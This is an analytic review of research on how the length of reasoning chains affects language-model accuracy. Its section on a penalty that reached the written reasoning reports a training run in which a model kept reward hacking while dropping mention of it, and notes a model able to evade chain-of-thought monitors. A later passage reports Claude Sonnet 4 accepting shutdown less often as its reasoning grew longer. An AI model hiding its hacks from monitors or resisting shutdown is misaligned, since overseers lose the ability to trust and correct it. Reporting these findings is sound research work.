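Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, a different group from the one that proved the result about permutations, looked at where in a chain the unneeded tokens are. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes their measure, the position of the first correct answer as a share of the chain's length. In one case the model had the answer after 500 tokens and then spent another 452 on checks and reformulations, which gives a value of 0.53. On MATH-500, the correct answer appeared well before the end in more than half of the problems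 that the models got right. This is verbose overthinking, reasoning that continues after the answer is settled and leaves it unchanged. (Continuing can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which is a separate problem.)

The measure somewhat overstates the waste because it uses the known solution to identify the first correct answer. The model doesn't have that solution, so some checking is still justified. But Huang and colleagues also found signs that the models could detect when their reasoning was complete. When the researchers followed several possible chains at once and kept those with the highest average probability over the whole chain, the chains were shorter and more often correct. At the end of these chains, the end-of-reasoning marker ranked first among the possible next tokens. Ordinary sampling often misses such chains because it picks one token at a time.

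The SAGE method extends the chain one reasoning step at a time and stops when the model signals that it is done. To teach models to do this by default, training used SAGE for two of the eight responses in each group and ordinary sampling for the other six. If the short responses are right, training reinforces them, and GRPO's division by length, where it remains in the formula, now favours brevity. Across six mathematics tests, the trained models used 44.1% fewer tokens on average and scored 2.1% higher. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 91.6% to 93% on MATH-500 while its responses shrank from 3,871 to 2,141 tokens. On a harder test, Qwen3-8B's responses shrank from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens without any loss of accuracy.

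These results are better evidence of waste than the position of the first correct answer, because the models actually worked without the missing tokens. They also show that outcome reward doesn't force chains to grow. It can shorten them if short correct answers appear often enough during training.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Grading the contents of a chain of reasoning is riskier than shortening it, because a model can learn to change what it writes without changing what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacks are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as making a test pass without fixing the program.

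Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and did not go into any production model. During training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its chain of thought would therefore have seen a great improvement, even as signs of hacking increased. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%.

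If the features track the number of hacks, there were roughly 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number that it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. So the 61% fall was mostly a change of vocabulary.

This outcome is unsurprising given how training assigns credit to tokens. A response that hacks and admits it is penalised, while one that hacks silently keeps its reward, so over many attempts the admission becomes less likely but the hack does not. In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. The evidence that it also caused the silence is less direct, because the quoted passage doesn't give the share of silent hacks for the comparison run.

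According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's stated policy is not to train directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning or use their output as a training signal. Zvi suspects that indirect pressure may still make reasoning harder to monitor. Gemini 4 Argon can often evade such monitors when it has reason to, but its performance on hard tasks then suffers.

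## How accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning

The fifth premise, that longer reasoning gives better answers, could mean that a model is right more often on questions where it writes more, that its longer attempts at the same question are right more often than its shorter ones, or that its accuracy on the same questions improves when a larger thinking budget makes it write more. The experimenter changes the length only in the third case. In the other two, the model determines how much it writes, so whatever made it write more may also have made its answer right or wrong.

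### Long answers to hard questions

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical questions and tasks. The reasoning models typically wrote more on the questions they got wrong. However, raising the effort setting of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models improved their scores on every dataset except PubMedQA and MedHALT-NOTA. The longer reasoning on wrong answers is therefore not enough to show that models would do better if they wrote less.

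The two findings are compatible because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions at two effort settings, with these invented results:

| Effort | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average length, right answers | Average length, wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 right, 1,000 tokens each | 40 right, 4,000 tokens each | 1,889 | 3,769 | 67.5% |
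| High | 96 right, 2,000 tokens each | 50 right, 8,000 tokens each | 4,055 | 7,556 | 73% |

At both settings, wrong answers are nearly twice as long as right ones, yet doubling the length raises accuracy. Warner and colleagues explain their results the same way. A length limit can strengthen the link between long answers and wrong ones, because an answer cut off at the limit is both very long and likely to be wrong. MiroThinker 1.5 30B reached the cap of 32,000 tokens in 13% of its evaluations.

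Moving from medium to high effort raised the larger gpt-oss model's average win rate against other models only slightly, from 0.577 to 0.587. An effort setting may change how a model reasons as well as how much it writes, so even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of length.

### Shortest and longest of twenty attempts

Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four open reasoning models answer each question 20 times. The questions came from three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, and from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA science questions. For each question, they compared the attempt with the shortest chain, the attempt with the longest chain, and a random attempt. The table shows the average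 percentage accuracy on the three competitions, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 (7,083) | 47.7 (12,270) | 28.9 (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 (5,791) | 55.5 (11,218) | 37.8 (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 (10,109) | 68.9 (14,685) | 56.7 (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3 (12,750) | 78.2 (18,954) | 58.9 (24,615) |

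The longest attempts did 12 to 19 points worse than random ones. The shortest did 2 to 16 points better than random ones on average, but there were exceptions. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest attempts and 72.3% with random ones, and random attempts were slightly ahead in three other combinations of model and test. Each problem in a 30-problem competition is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences mean little. Hassid and colleagues left out attempts that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, so unfinished answers do not explain the gap.

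Harder problems still took more reasoning. The Nemotron model used about 5,700 tokens per attempt on the easiest third of the competition problems and 16,600 on the hardest third. Within each third, its correct attempts were shorter than its incorrect ones.

A bad start can make an attempt both long and wrong, so these results don't show that the model would have been right if it had stopped sooner. A model that finds a good approach early writes little and is usually right, but if it starts badly, it tries one approach after another and is often wrong, and cutting its reasoning short would not fix that.

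Reasoning length can still help choose among attempts. Hassid and colleagues run several attempts in parallel, stop them all once the first few have finished reasoning, and take a majority vote among the finished ones. Voting among the first three to finish beat an ordinary vote among all attempts at every budget they tried, and took up to a third less time. Taking only the first to finish worked best on small budgets, but for three of the four models, ordinary voting beat this method once the total budget passed 45,000 to 100,000 tokens.

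They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions answered by QwQ-32B, using the shortest, a random or the longest of ten answers to each. The model trained on the shortest answers averaged 57.9% on the competitions, compared with 56.3% for random answers and 56.0% for the longest. The difference is small, and the shortest answers were probably also more often correct, which could account for it. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), training models to prefer shorter responses mostly shortened the incorrect ones, which had been much longer to begin with. The correct ones shrank by 10% to 25%.

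### Abandoned steps as a better predictor

Length may be a proxy for some more specific feature of a reasoning chain. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 chains per question with each of ten reasoning models. To compare only chains for the same question, they subtracted the question's average length and average correctness from each chain's values. For most models, longer chains were less often correct, and the link was clearest on harder mathematics problems.

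The failed-step fraction was a better predictor. It is the share of a chain's steps that belong to lines of reasoning the model later abandons. To measure it, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a diagram of its steps and mark the abandoned ones. A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. On the 2025 AIME, out of 64 attempts, picking the one with the lowest fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. Picking the shortest attempt also helped most models, though usually less, and it did not help GPT-OSS-120B.

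This selection test shows only that the fraction predicts which attempts are right, although Feng and colleagues treat it as causal evidence. Their other experiment is closer to a causal test. They cut off chains that had ended in a wrong answer after an abandoned branch, then let the model continue eight times, with or without that branch in the text. Removing the last such branch raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. An abandoned branch can therefore make the reasoning that follows less accurate. The size of the effect is less certain, because every chain had originally failed. Abandoned branches in successful chains may do less damage, or may even help by ruling out a bad approach.

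He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TO THINK OR NOT TO THINK*, found that among attempts at the same question, length mattered mainly when the model solved that question in between a quarter and three quarters of its attempts. On these questions, the accuracy of three Qwen3 models was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct attempts, and lower for shorter and longer attempts. On easier and harder questions, accuracy hardly changed with length. The peak is partly a result of the measurement, because He and colleagues expressed each length relative to the correct attempts, which necessarily cluster around their own average. Still, the lower accuracy of the shorter attempts is a reason not to treat every short chain as a good sign.

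### Making a model continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, changed the length of the reasoning directly. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced the marker with the word "Wait", so that the model continued. They used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and on two harder mathematics tests.

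Ghosal and colleagues attribute both to growing randomness in the answers. In their simplified picture, the possible answers lie along a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_π and variance σ_π², and the reward for an answer follows another, with mean μ_r and variance σ_r². The average reward is then

exp( −(μ_r − μ_π)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²)) ) / √(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²))

The expected reward is highest when σ_r² + σ_π² equals (μ_r − μ_π)², the squared distance between the two means. If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, spreading the answers out at first brings more of them close to the best answer, but too much spread scatters too many elsewhere. If the typical answer is already the best one, any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

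The answers did become more varied, with their entropy (a measure of unpredictability) on GSM8K rising from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains in accuracy are largely an illusion, but that doesn't follow. A near miss on a word problem counts as wrong, and random scatter over all possible numbers would seldom hit the right one. A model that is right 87% of the time instead of 82% has become more accurate, whatever the cause. Greater variation explains the later fall in accuracy better, although the rising entropy could be a result of the model's confusion rather than its cause.

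They also used the same number of tokens for several independent chains and took a majority vote on the answer. With about 16,000 tokens per question on GSM8K, voting raised accuracy by 10.1 points over ordinary reasoning, while repeated "Waits" lowered it by 11.8 points. Extra tokens can therefore help a model that gains nothing from a single long chain.

These results don't contradict the gains Warner and colleagues found with higher effort. The gpt-oss models have built-in effort levels and end their own reasoning at each level. Ghosal and colleagues used small models and repeatedly made them continue after they had finished reasoning, which their training may not have prepared them for.

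Shortening the reasoning can also make answers worse. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared prompts that led models to write different amounts. It found that each question had a fairly sharp token threshold, below which the model failed and above which it succeeded. Accuracy depended mainly on how much the model wrote, and much less on how the prompt shortened its reasoning.

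### Why there can be a best length

One explanation for a rise followed by a fall is that splitting a problem makes each step easier but adds chances to slip. Suppose a problem has difficulty 24, for instance a sum with 24 additions, and a model splits it into N equal steps. At each step there is a 1% chance of a slip, such as copying the wrong number. There is also a chance of 0.001 × (24/N)² that the step's own calculation goes wrong, which grows quickly with the size of the step. The answer is right only if every step is right, so the accuracy is

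A(N) = [0.99 × (1 − 0.001 × (24/N)²)]ᴺ

| Steps (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42% | 72% | 83% | 86% | 84% | 77% |

With two steps, each step contains 12 additions, and its calculation fails 14.4% of the time. With 24 steps, each calculation is almost always right, but slips across the 24 steps cause more than a fifth of attempts to fail.

When the errors are small, the total chance of failure is roughly 0.01N + 0.576/N. The first term grows with N and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when N is the square root of 57.6, or about 7.6, so eight steps are best.

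A stronger model might make a quarter as many calculation errors but just as many slips. The second term then falls to 0.144/N, and the best N is about 3.8, because splitting the problem prevents fewer calculation errors while each extra step adds the same risk of a slip. With four steps, this model is right 93% of the time, compared with 83% for the weaker one. With 24 steps it is right 78% of the time, hardly better than the weaker model's 77%, because nearly all the remaining errors are slips. If it also made a quarter as many slips, its best number of steps would again be about 7.6. Whether stronger models need shorter chains therefore depends on which kind of error they avoid.

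Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, developed the general version of this argument. (They are a different group from the one that capped long responses in training.) Their formula for the accuracy of a chain with N steps is

A(N) = α[(1 − σ(T))(1 − E(N, M, T))]ᴺ

Here T is the difficulty of the whole problem, M is the size of the largest subproblem that the model can solve in one step, and α is a constant. σ(T) is the chance of writing down the wrong subproblem, which grows with T, and E is the chance of solving a subproblem wrongly. In the simplest case, σ = T/C for some constant C, and E = T/(NM). The best number of steps is then

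N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, the inverse of f(z) = zeᶻ. If the chance of writing the wrong subproblem is 1%, the formula gives a best step size of about 13% of the largest the network could handle. N* falls as M grows, because in this model a stronger network solves subproblems better but is no better at writing them. N* rises with T, but the best step size rises too, because harder problems make every extra step riskier.

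Wu and colleagues trained small transformers to add up lists of numbers in steps of different sizes. On sums with 24 additions, one of these networks was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. They then trained it further by rewarding correct final answers. Before this training, the network used an even mixture of chain lengths; afterward, it used five steps most often.

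One experiment had ordinary language models generate 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. That gap is probably an overestimate, because the best length was the one that scored highest in the sample, which is partly luck, and 30 problems is a small number. The direction of the trend is more convincing than its size, because the small networks also did best with fewer steps when they had more layers.

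Wu and colleagues assume in their formula that one mistake ruins the answer, and they do not model checking or backtracking separately. But reasoning models often recover from errors, as von Recum and colleagues found when they inserted false steps. Some tokens in a long chain may therefore reduce the chance of failure instead of adding to it. The formula describes how finely a model should divide its work, and is less informative about a model that goes back over finished work.

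### Rival explanations of the fall

Three other theories published in 2026 explain the loss of accuracy differently. In Wu and colleagues' simplest formula, the tenth step of a chain is as reliable as the first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that steps become less reliable as the chain grows, because attention to the current state weakens as more text accumulates. The chance of an error at step d is

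ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the initial error rate, γ sets how fast attention weakens, and L is the number of steps over which attention stays usable. With the values they fitted to GPT-4o, the error rate is about 2% at the start and 4% by step 20. On puzzles about rearranging objects, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when the solution took 10 moves and 34% when it took 30. A constant error rate that gave 78% at 10 moves would give 47% at 30.

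This extra loss is real, but its cause is less clear. Guo and colleagues calculate that attention's total capacity far exceeds what the puzzles need, so they attribute the loss to the quality of each retrieval. The measured growth in attention entropy accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that the theory requires, and they did not measure the rest directly. They also used the number of moves in the shortest solution as a stand-in for position in the chain. The model has to find those moves as well as keep track of them, so the longer puzzles may simply be harder to search.

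Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, study errors that are systematic, not random. Their simplified attention network has to infer the unknown weights of a linear equation from examples in its prompt. It starts with an estimate of zero and applies the same learned correction again and again. After t steps the remaining error is

w − ŵₜ = (I − A*S/α)ᵗ w

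where w holds the true weights, ŵₜ is the estimate, I is the identity matrix, A* is the learned correction, S describes the examples and α is the number of examples per unknown weight. Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix. This can shrink the error in one direction and magnify it in another. An error of 10 that halves at each step is down to 0.3 after five steps, but an error of 0.1 that grows by a fifth each time reaches 3.8 after 20. The total can therefore fall at first and rise later.

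The variety of the training tasks determines which of these happens in the long run. Below a critical level of variety, the error eventually grows with every step, while above it the error shrinks to zero, or to a nonzero level that further reasoning can't lower if the prompt has fewer examples than there are unknown weights. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same qualitative behaviour in networks with ordinary attention, though only on this one artificial task.

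In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat a chain as a series of choices. A model that answers directly must choose among all possible answers at once. A chain can divide that choice into n smaller ones with m options each, where mⁿ is the number of possible answers. They argue that the error in a choice among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. The best number of options per choice is then e^(d/2).

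For example, suppose there are 4,096 possible answers and d = 4, so that the error on each choice grows with the square root of m, the number of options. In arbitrary units, the total error is 64 for a single choice, 16 for two choices with 64 options each, about 11 for four choices with eight options each, and 17 for twelve choices with two options each. Splitting reduces the total error until each choice has about seven options. Beyond that, longer reasoning makes the model worse, because the extra steps add more error than the smaller choices remove. These figures are upper bounds on the error, so the true best length may be different.

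Experiments could test where the theories differ. In Nadgir and colleagues' theory, more training data makes every choice more accurate by the same factor, so it lowers the error without changing the best length. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the best chain gets shorter if the model gets better at solving subproblems for any reason. Nadgir and colleagues also disagree that a harder problem necessarily needs a longer chain, since in their theory the benefit of reasoning depends on the number of possible answers and on d.

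Majority voting can also help distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A vote should remove many random errors, because they differ from one chain to the next, but not a systematic error such as Takanami and Pehlevan describe, which would recur in every chain. Voting produced large gains in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that much of the error in their models was random. However, the vote was among shorter chains, in which a systematic error would have grown less.

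Guo and colleagues tried to distinguish their theory from the idea that models merely choose the wrong length. Training a model on chains of the best length improved its accuracy by only 0.9 points, and prompting it to reason for longer improved it by 0.8. They take this as evidence of a limit in the architecture. But they decided themselves how much improvement to expect if models were merely choosing the wrong length, and Wu and colleagues had made no such prediction. Small gains from one round of training are also weak evidence of a limit that no training could overcome.

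### Length in stronger models

Reasoning length is a poor guide to accuracy across different models. On the medical questions with checkable answers, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500 tokens on average, while the open model GLM 4.7 used about 2,700 and had a slightly lower win rate. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also did well but used far more tokens than GPT-5.2.

The same holds for newer models. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 125 spatial puzzles that they had to solve by clicking and dragging in a web browser. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the models, with 74.1%, compared with 94.1% for people. The stronger models did not reason more overall than the weaker ones, but they spent more of their reasoning on the hard tasks. Wu and colleagues' formula predicts both results, since a stronger model needs fewer steps for a given problem and a harder problem needs more.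 But the models also differ in other ways, including size and training, so the comparison cannot show that focusing their reasoning on hard tasks made the stronger models better.

On these puzzles, longer reasoning may not help with the main difficulty. Ding and colleagues found that most failures of the strongest models came from misreading the screenshot. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with its reasoning turned off, on 55,000 solutions containing only clicks and drags. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above the 32.0% of Kimi K3, the best open model they had tested.

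## How longer reasoning leads to wrong answers

When accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, the text of the reasoning chains gives some idea of what went wrong. Some chains focus on irrelevant details from the question. Others discard a correct answer, keep returning to the same wrong ones, or lose track of the current step in a long procedure.

### Irrelevant details in the question

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks designed so that more reasoning makes models less accurate, and varies the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, the prompts for Claude and the open models requested a certain amount of reasoning by combining a phrase such as "don't think", "think harder" or "ultrathink" with a token limit, while OpenAI's models ran at their own low, medium and high settings. In the natural setup, the prompt did not mention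 length. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers by length and compared the ranks across questions.

The natural setup has the same weakness as Hassid and colleagues' comparison of short and long attempts, because a bad start can make an attempt both long and wrong. The controlled setup avoids this problem, but the amount of reasoning requested in the prompt correlated only modestly with the amount the models wrote.

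The simplest task gives the model a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", then one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities, and finally asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, and all the models were almost always right with little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest, but only in the natural setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, perhaps partly because it wrote less on these questions.

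In many of the failed chains, the model considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt. That approach often works, since most exam questions don't include irrelevant numbers. When the distractors were pieces of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, but R1's hardly changed and o3's rose with longer reasoning.

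Another version imitated famous puzzles. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often linked the question to the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution, although the answer is just one room. In the controlled setup, adding distractors to these questions raised accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because the distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

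Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model made smaller errors, and for most of them reasoning length no longer mattered. Without examples, a model can find a plausible reason to give weight to almost any detail and has no data to check it against.

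The third task was a set of 200 logic puzzles that involve using clues to work out, for example, which position the designer is in. The largest puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve without false starts, well within the limit of 16,000. In the natural setup, longer attempts were less accurate. The shortest usually worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often tried every possible arrangement and cast doubt on earlier deductions. Of the three models that Gema and colleagues describe in detail, only R1 became clearly less accurate with longer reasoning in the controlled setup. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, while o3's showed no clear trend on most puzzles and rose on the largest.

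Gema and colleagues suggest that a set reasoning budget may discourage aimless exploration. An early mistake would explain the difference equally well, because a model that has misread a clue will run into contradictions and keep writing. The fruit question is better evidence that longer reasoning itself does harm, because Opus 4's accuracy fell in both setups. Even on that question, though, a word like "ultrathink" may have led the model to expect a trick.

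Many tasks showed no such decline. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. One of them, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to school word problems, so irrelevant text doesn't always mislead a model that reasons for longer. Accuracy also declined little on a set of older tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

The study also included questions about attitudes, such as how the model would feel about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning got longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend for any model.

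Later work found similar effects with other tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also ranked five answers to each question by length, using four existing tests. Longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on the other two when there were no distractors, but they were less accurate on all four when there were distractors that looked relevant. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) placed stray instructions in a reference text that the model should have treated only as information. Turning reasoning on made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters more likely to fail, and only larger models benefited. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the fruit, grade and logic tasks on models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the strongest current models still make these mistakes.

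### Correct answers that the model abandons

Verbose overthinking only wastes tokens, but in harmful overthinking the model reaches a correct answer, continues, and ends with a wrong one. To measure both, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used the following test:

1. The model writes a full chain, which the researchers split into steps at the line breaks.
2. They cut the chain off after each step, and also before the first one. They then add a sentence in which the model suddenly has the answer, so that it has to give one.
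3. If one of these answers is correct but the answer at the end of the full chain is wrong, the case counts as harmful overthinking.

Most of the tests used questions about pictures, but Caldarella and colleagues also tested two language models on text alone. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right. The difference between the last two columns is the rate of harmful overthinking.

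| Model and test | No chain | Full chain | Right at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

Caldarella and colleagues present the last column as the accuracy of a model that stops at the best moment. No real model could do this, because identifying that moment requires knowing the correct answer. The measure also counts correct answers reached by chance. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that models forced to answer at intermediate points briefly changed their answer about three times per chain. A model that picked at random among four options at five points would hit the correct one at least once 76% of the time.

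Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the AIME results, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a model that works through several candidates may briefly favour the right one without good reason. On the picture questions, harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%). Caldarella and colleagues take this as evidence against luck, but the open questions may also have been harder, in which case more chains would end in a wrong answer.

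*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives a much lower estimate for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. In 379 chains on mathematics problems, the model resumed reasoning from the first checkpoint where its answer was correct, regardless of what happened later in the original chain. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, so the model kept or recovered the correct answer about 96% of the time. The paper also notes that the number of reversals depends on how often researchers ask the model for an answer, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

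Losing a few right answers this way can be acceptable if longer reasoning corrects more wrong ones. Suppose a model already has the right answer to 60 of 100 questions. If it kept reasoning, it would get about two of those wrong, but if it also solved five of the other 40, its total would rise to about 63.

In one example of a reversal from Caldarella and colleagues, a model has to say what would decrease in a food web if the gulls disappeared. It first answers krill, which is correct, presumably because more herring would survive to eat them. It goes on to explain that the herring would increase. Then, with no new information and no arithmetic error, it changes its final answer to herring, contradicting its own explanation.

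Caldarella and colleagues had another language model classify 4,842 harmful cases from the picture tests. Most of the errors were faulty logic or a new misreading of the picture, and arithmetic was not the most common cause for any combination of model and test. In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misdescribed part of the wall and changed its answer to five.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters at reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the limit and added "Wait" if a model tried to finish early. They then manually reviewed 80 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-32B had gone from a right answer to a wrong one on the AIME. In 54 cases, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and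 in the other 10, its text became repetitive or unfocused.

These cases show what reversals look like, but they are weaker evidence of how common reversals are. Zhou and colleagues' totals are inconsistent. From 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, they count 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, which should have lowered accuracy, but they report that it rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. The added "Wait" may also have encouraged the model to doubt its answer. To check this, they looked at long chains that the model had written without "Wait", and accuracy also fell as these chains got longer. But most of these chains came from harder problems, so difficulty could account for the decline.

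If reversals happen because a model continues too long, stopping it earlier should help. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops the chain once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. The table shows the averages for the picture tests.

| Steps without a change before stopping | Accuracy (%) | Average steps written | Harmful overthinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
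| No early stopping | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

The five-step rule removed almost half of the steps and the two-step rule about 70%, but accuracy fell slightly and the measured rate of harmful overthinking rose. This can happen when the rule stops a model after it has switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but before it would have switched back. The size of the increase is doubtful. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions that the model had right at some point. Cutting chains short can't raise that share, yet in the table it rises from 76.6% to 82.7% with the five-step rule, so the two rows can't describe the same chains measured in the same way. Even without the harmful rate, the fall in accuracy shows that this way of stopping didn't solve the problem.

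*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* shows why a model's current answer is a poor signal for when to stop. At 90 points where the small model had the right answer, the experimenters inserted a wrong answer and a sentence in which the model said it had made an error. When they forced an answer immediately after, it matched the inserted one 64.4% of the time and was correct only 32.2%. The paper concludes that the model should keep reasoning in this situation. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from inserted mistakes within a few sentences. A rule that stopped them before they recovered would have left them with the wrong answer.

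### Returning to the same wrong answers

A chain can also get longer without reaching the right answer. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested models on browser puzzles) gave models programming problems with specific inputs and had them work out the results by hand. They noticed that failed chains often moved from one wrong answer to another, returned to answers the model had already rejected, and repeated the same checks. They call this harmful oscillation, as opposed to self-correction, in which the model finds a specific mistake and fixes it.

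GPT-5 counted 1.03 oscillations per chain in the open model QwQ's failed attempts at the easiest level of problems, and 0.2 in its successful ones. This doesn't show that oscillation caused the failures, because a model may go back and forth more when it can't find the answer, and a longer chain has more room for oscillations.

The behaviour is clearer in a puzzle where the model has to find a word in a grid of letters by tracing a path through neighbouring cells. QwQ found an average of only 4.9 different partial paths per attempt and kept checking the same ones. In one chain, it wrote that it would take a different route after the third letter, then listed a sequence of cells it had already tried.

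The chain contained everything the model needed to avoid this repetition, but the model didn't use it. Written results work as memory only if later passes find them, and the same weakness appeared when QwQ had to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. About 98% of its equations were correct, so arithmetic was not the main problem. In one case the target was 1,973, and the model correctly worked out that −29,780 needed a partner of 31,753. It then wrote that this number was not present, although it was in the list and the model had written it down earlier in the chain. With 1,000 numbers in the list, QwQ failed every time.

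Longer reasoning still helped on average. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its accuracy from 84.2% to 86.6% on the easiest level and from 27.8% to 33.6% on the hardest. Ding and colleagues estimate that problems on the hardest level take about a million tokens to work through. The open models could write only 32,000 tokens, so they could solve these problems only by guessing or finding a shortcut, and their failures on them are little evidence of how a long chain goes wrong.

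### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The best-known study of long procedures is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which used four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks and taking pairs of people across a river.

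They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning. The results fell into three ranges:

- On the simplest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On puzzles of medium size, the reasoning models did better.
- On the largest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model, though the reasoning models could handle somewhat larger puzzles before this happened.

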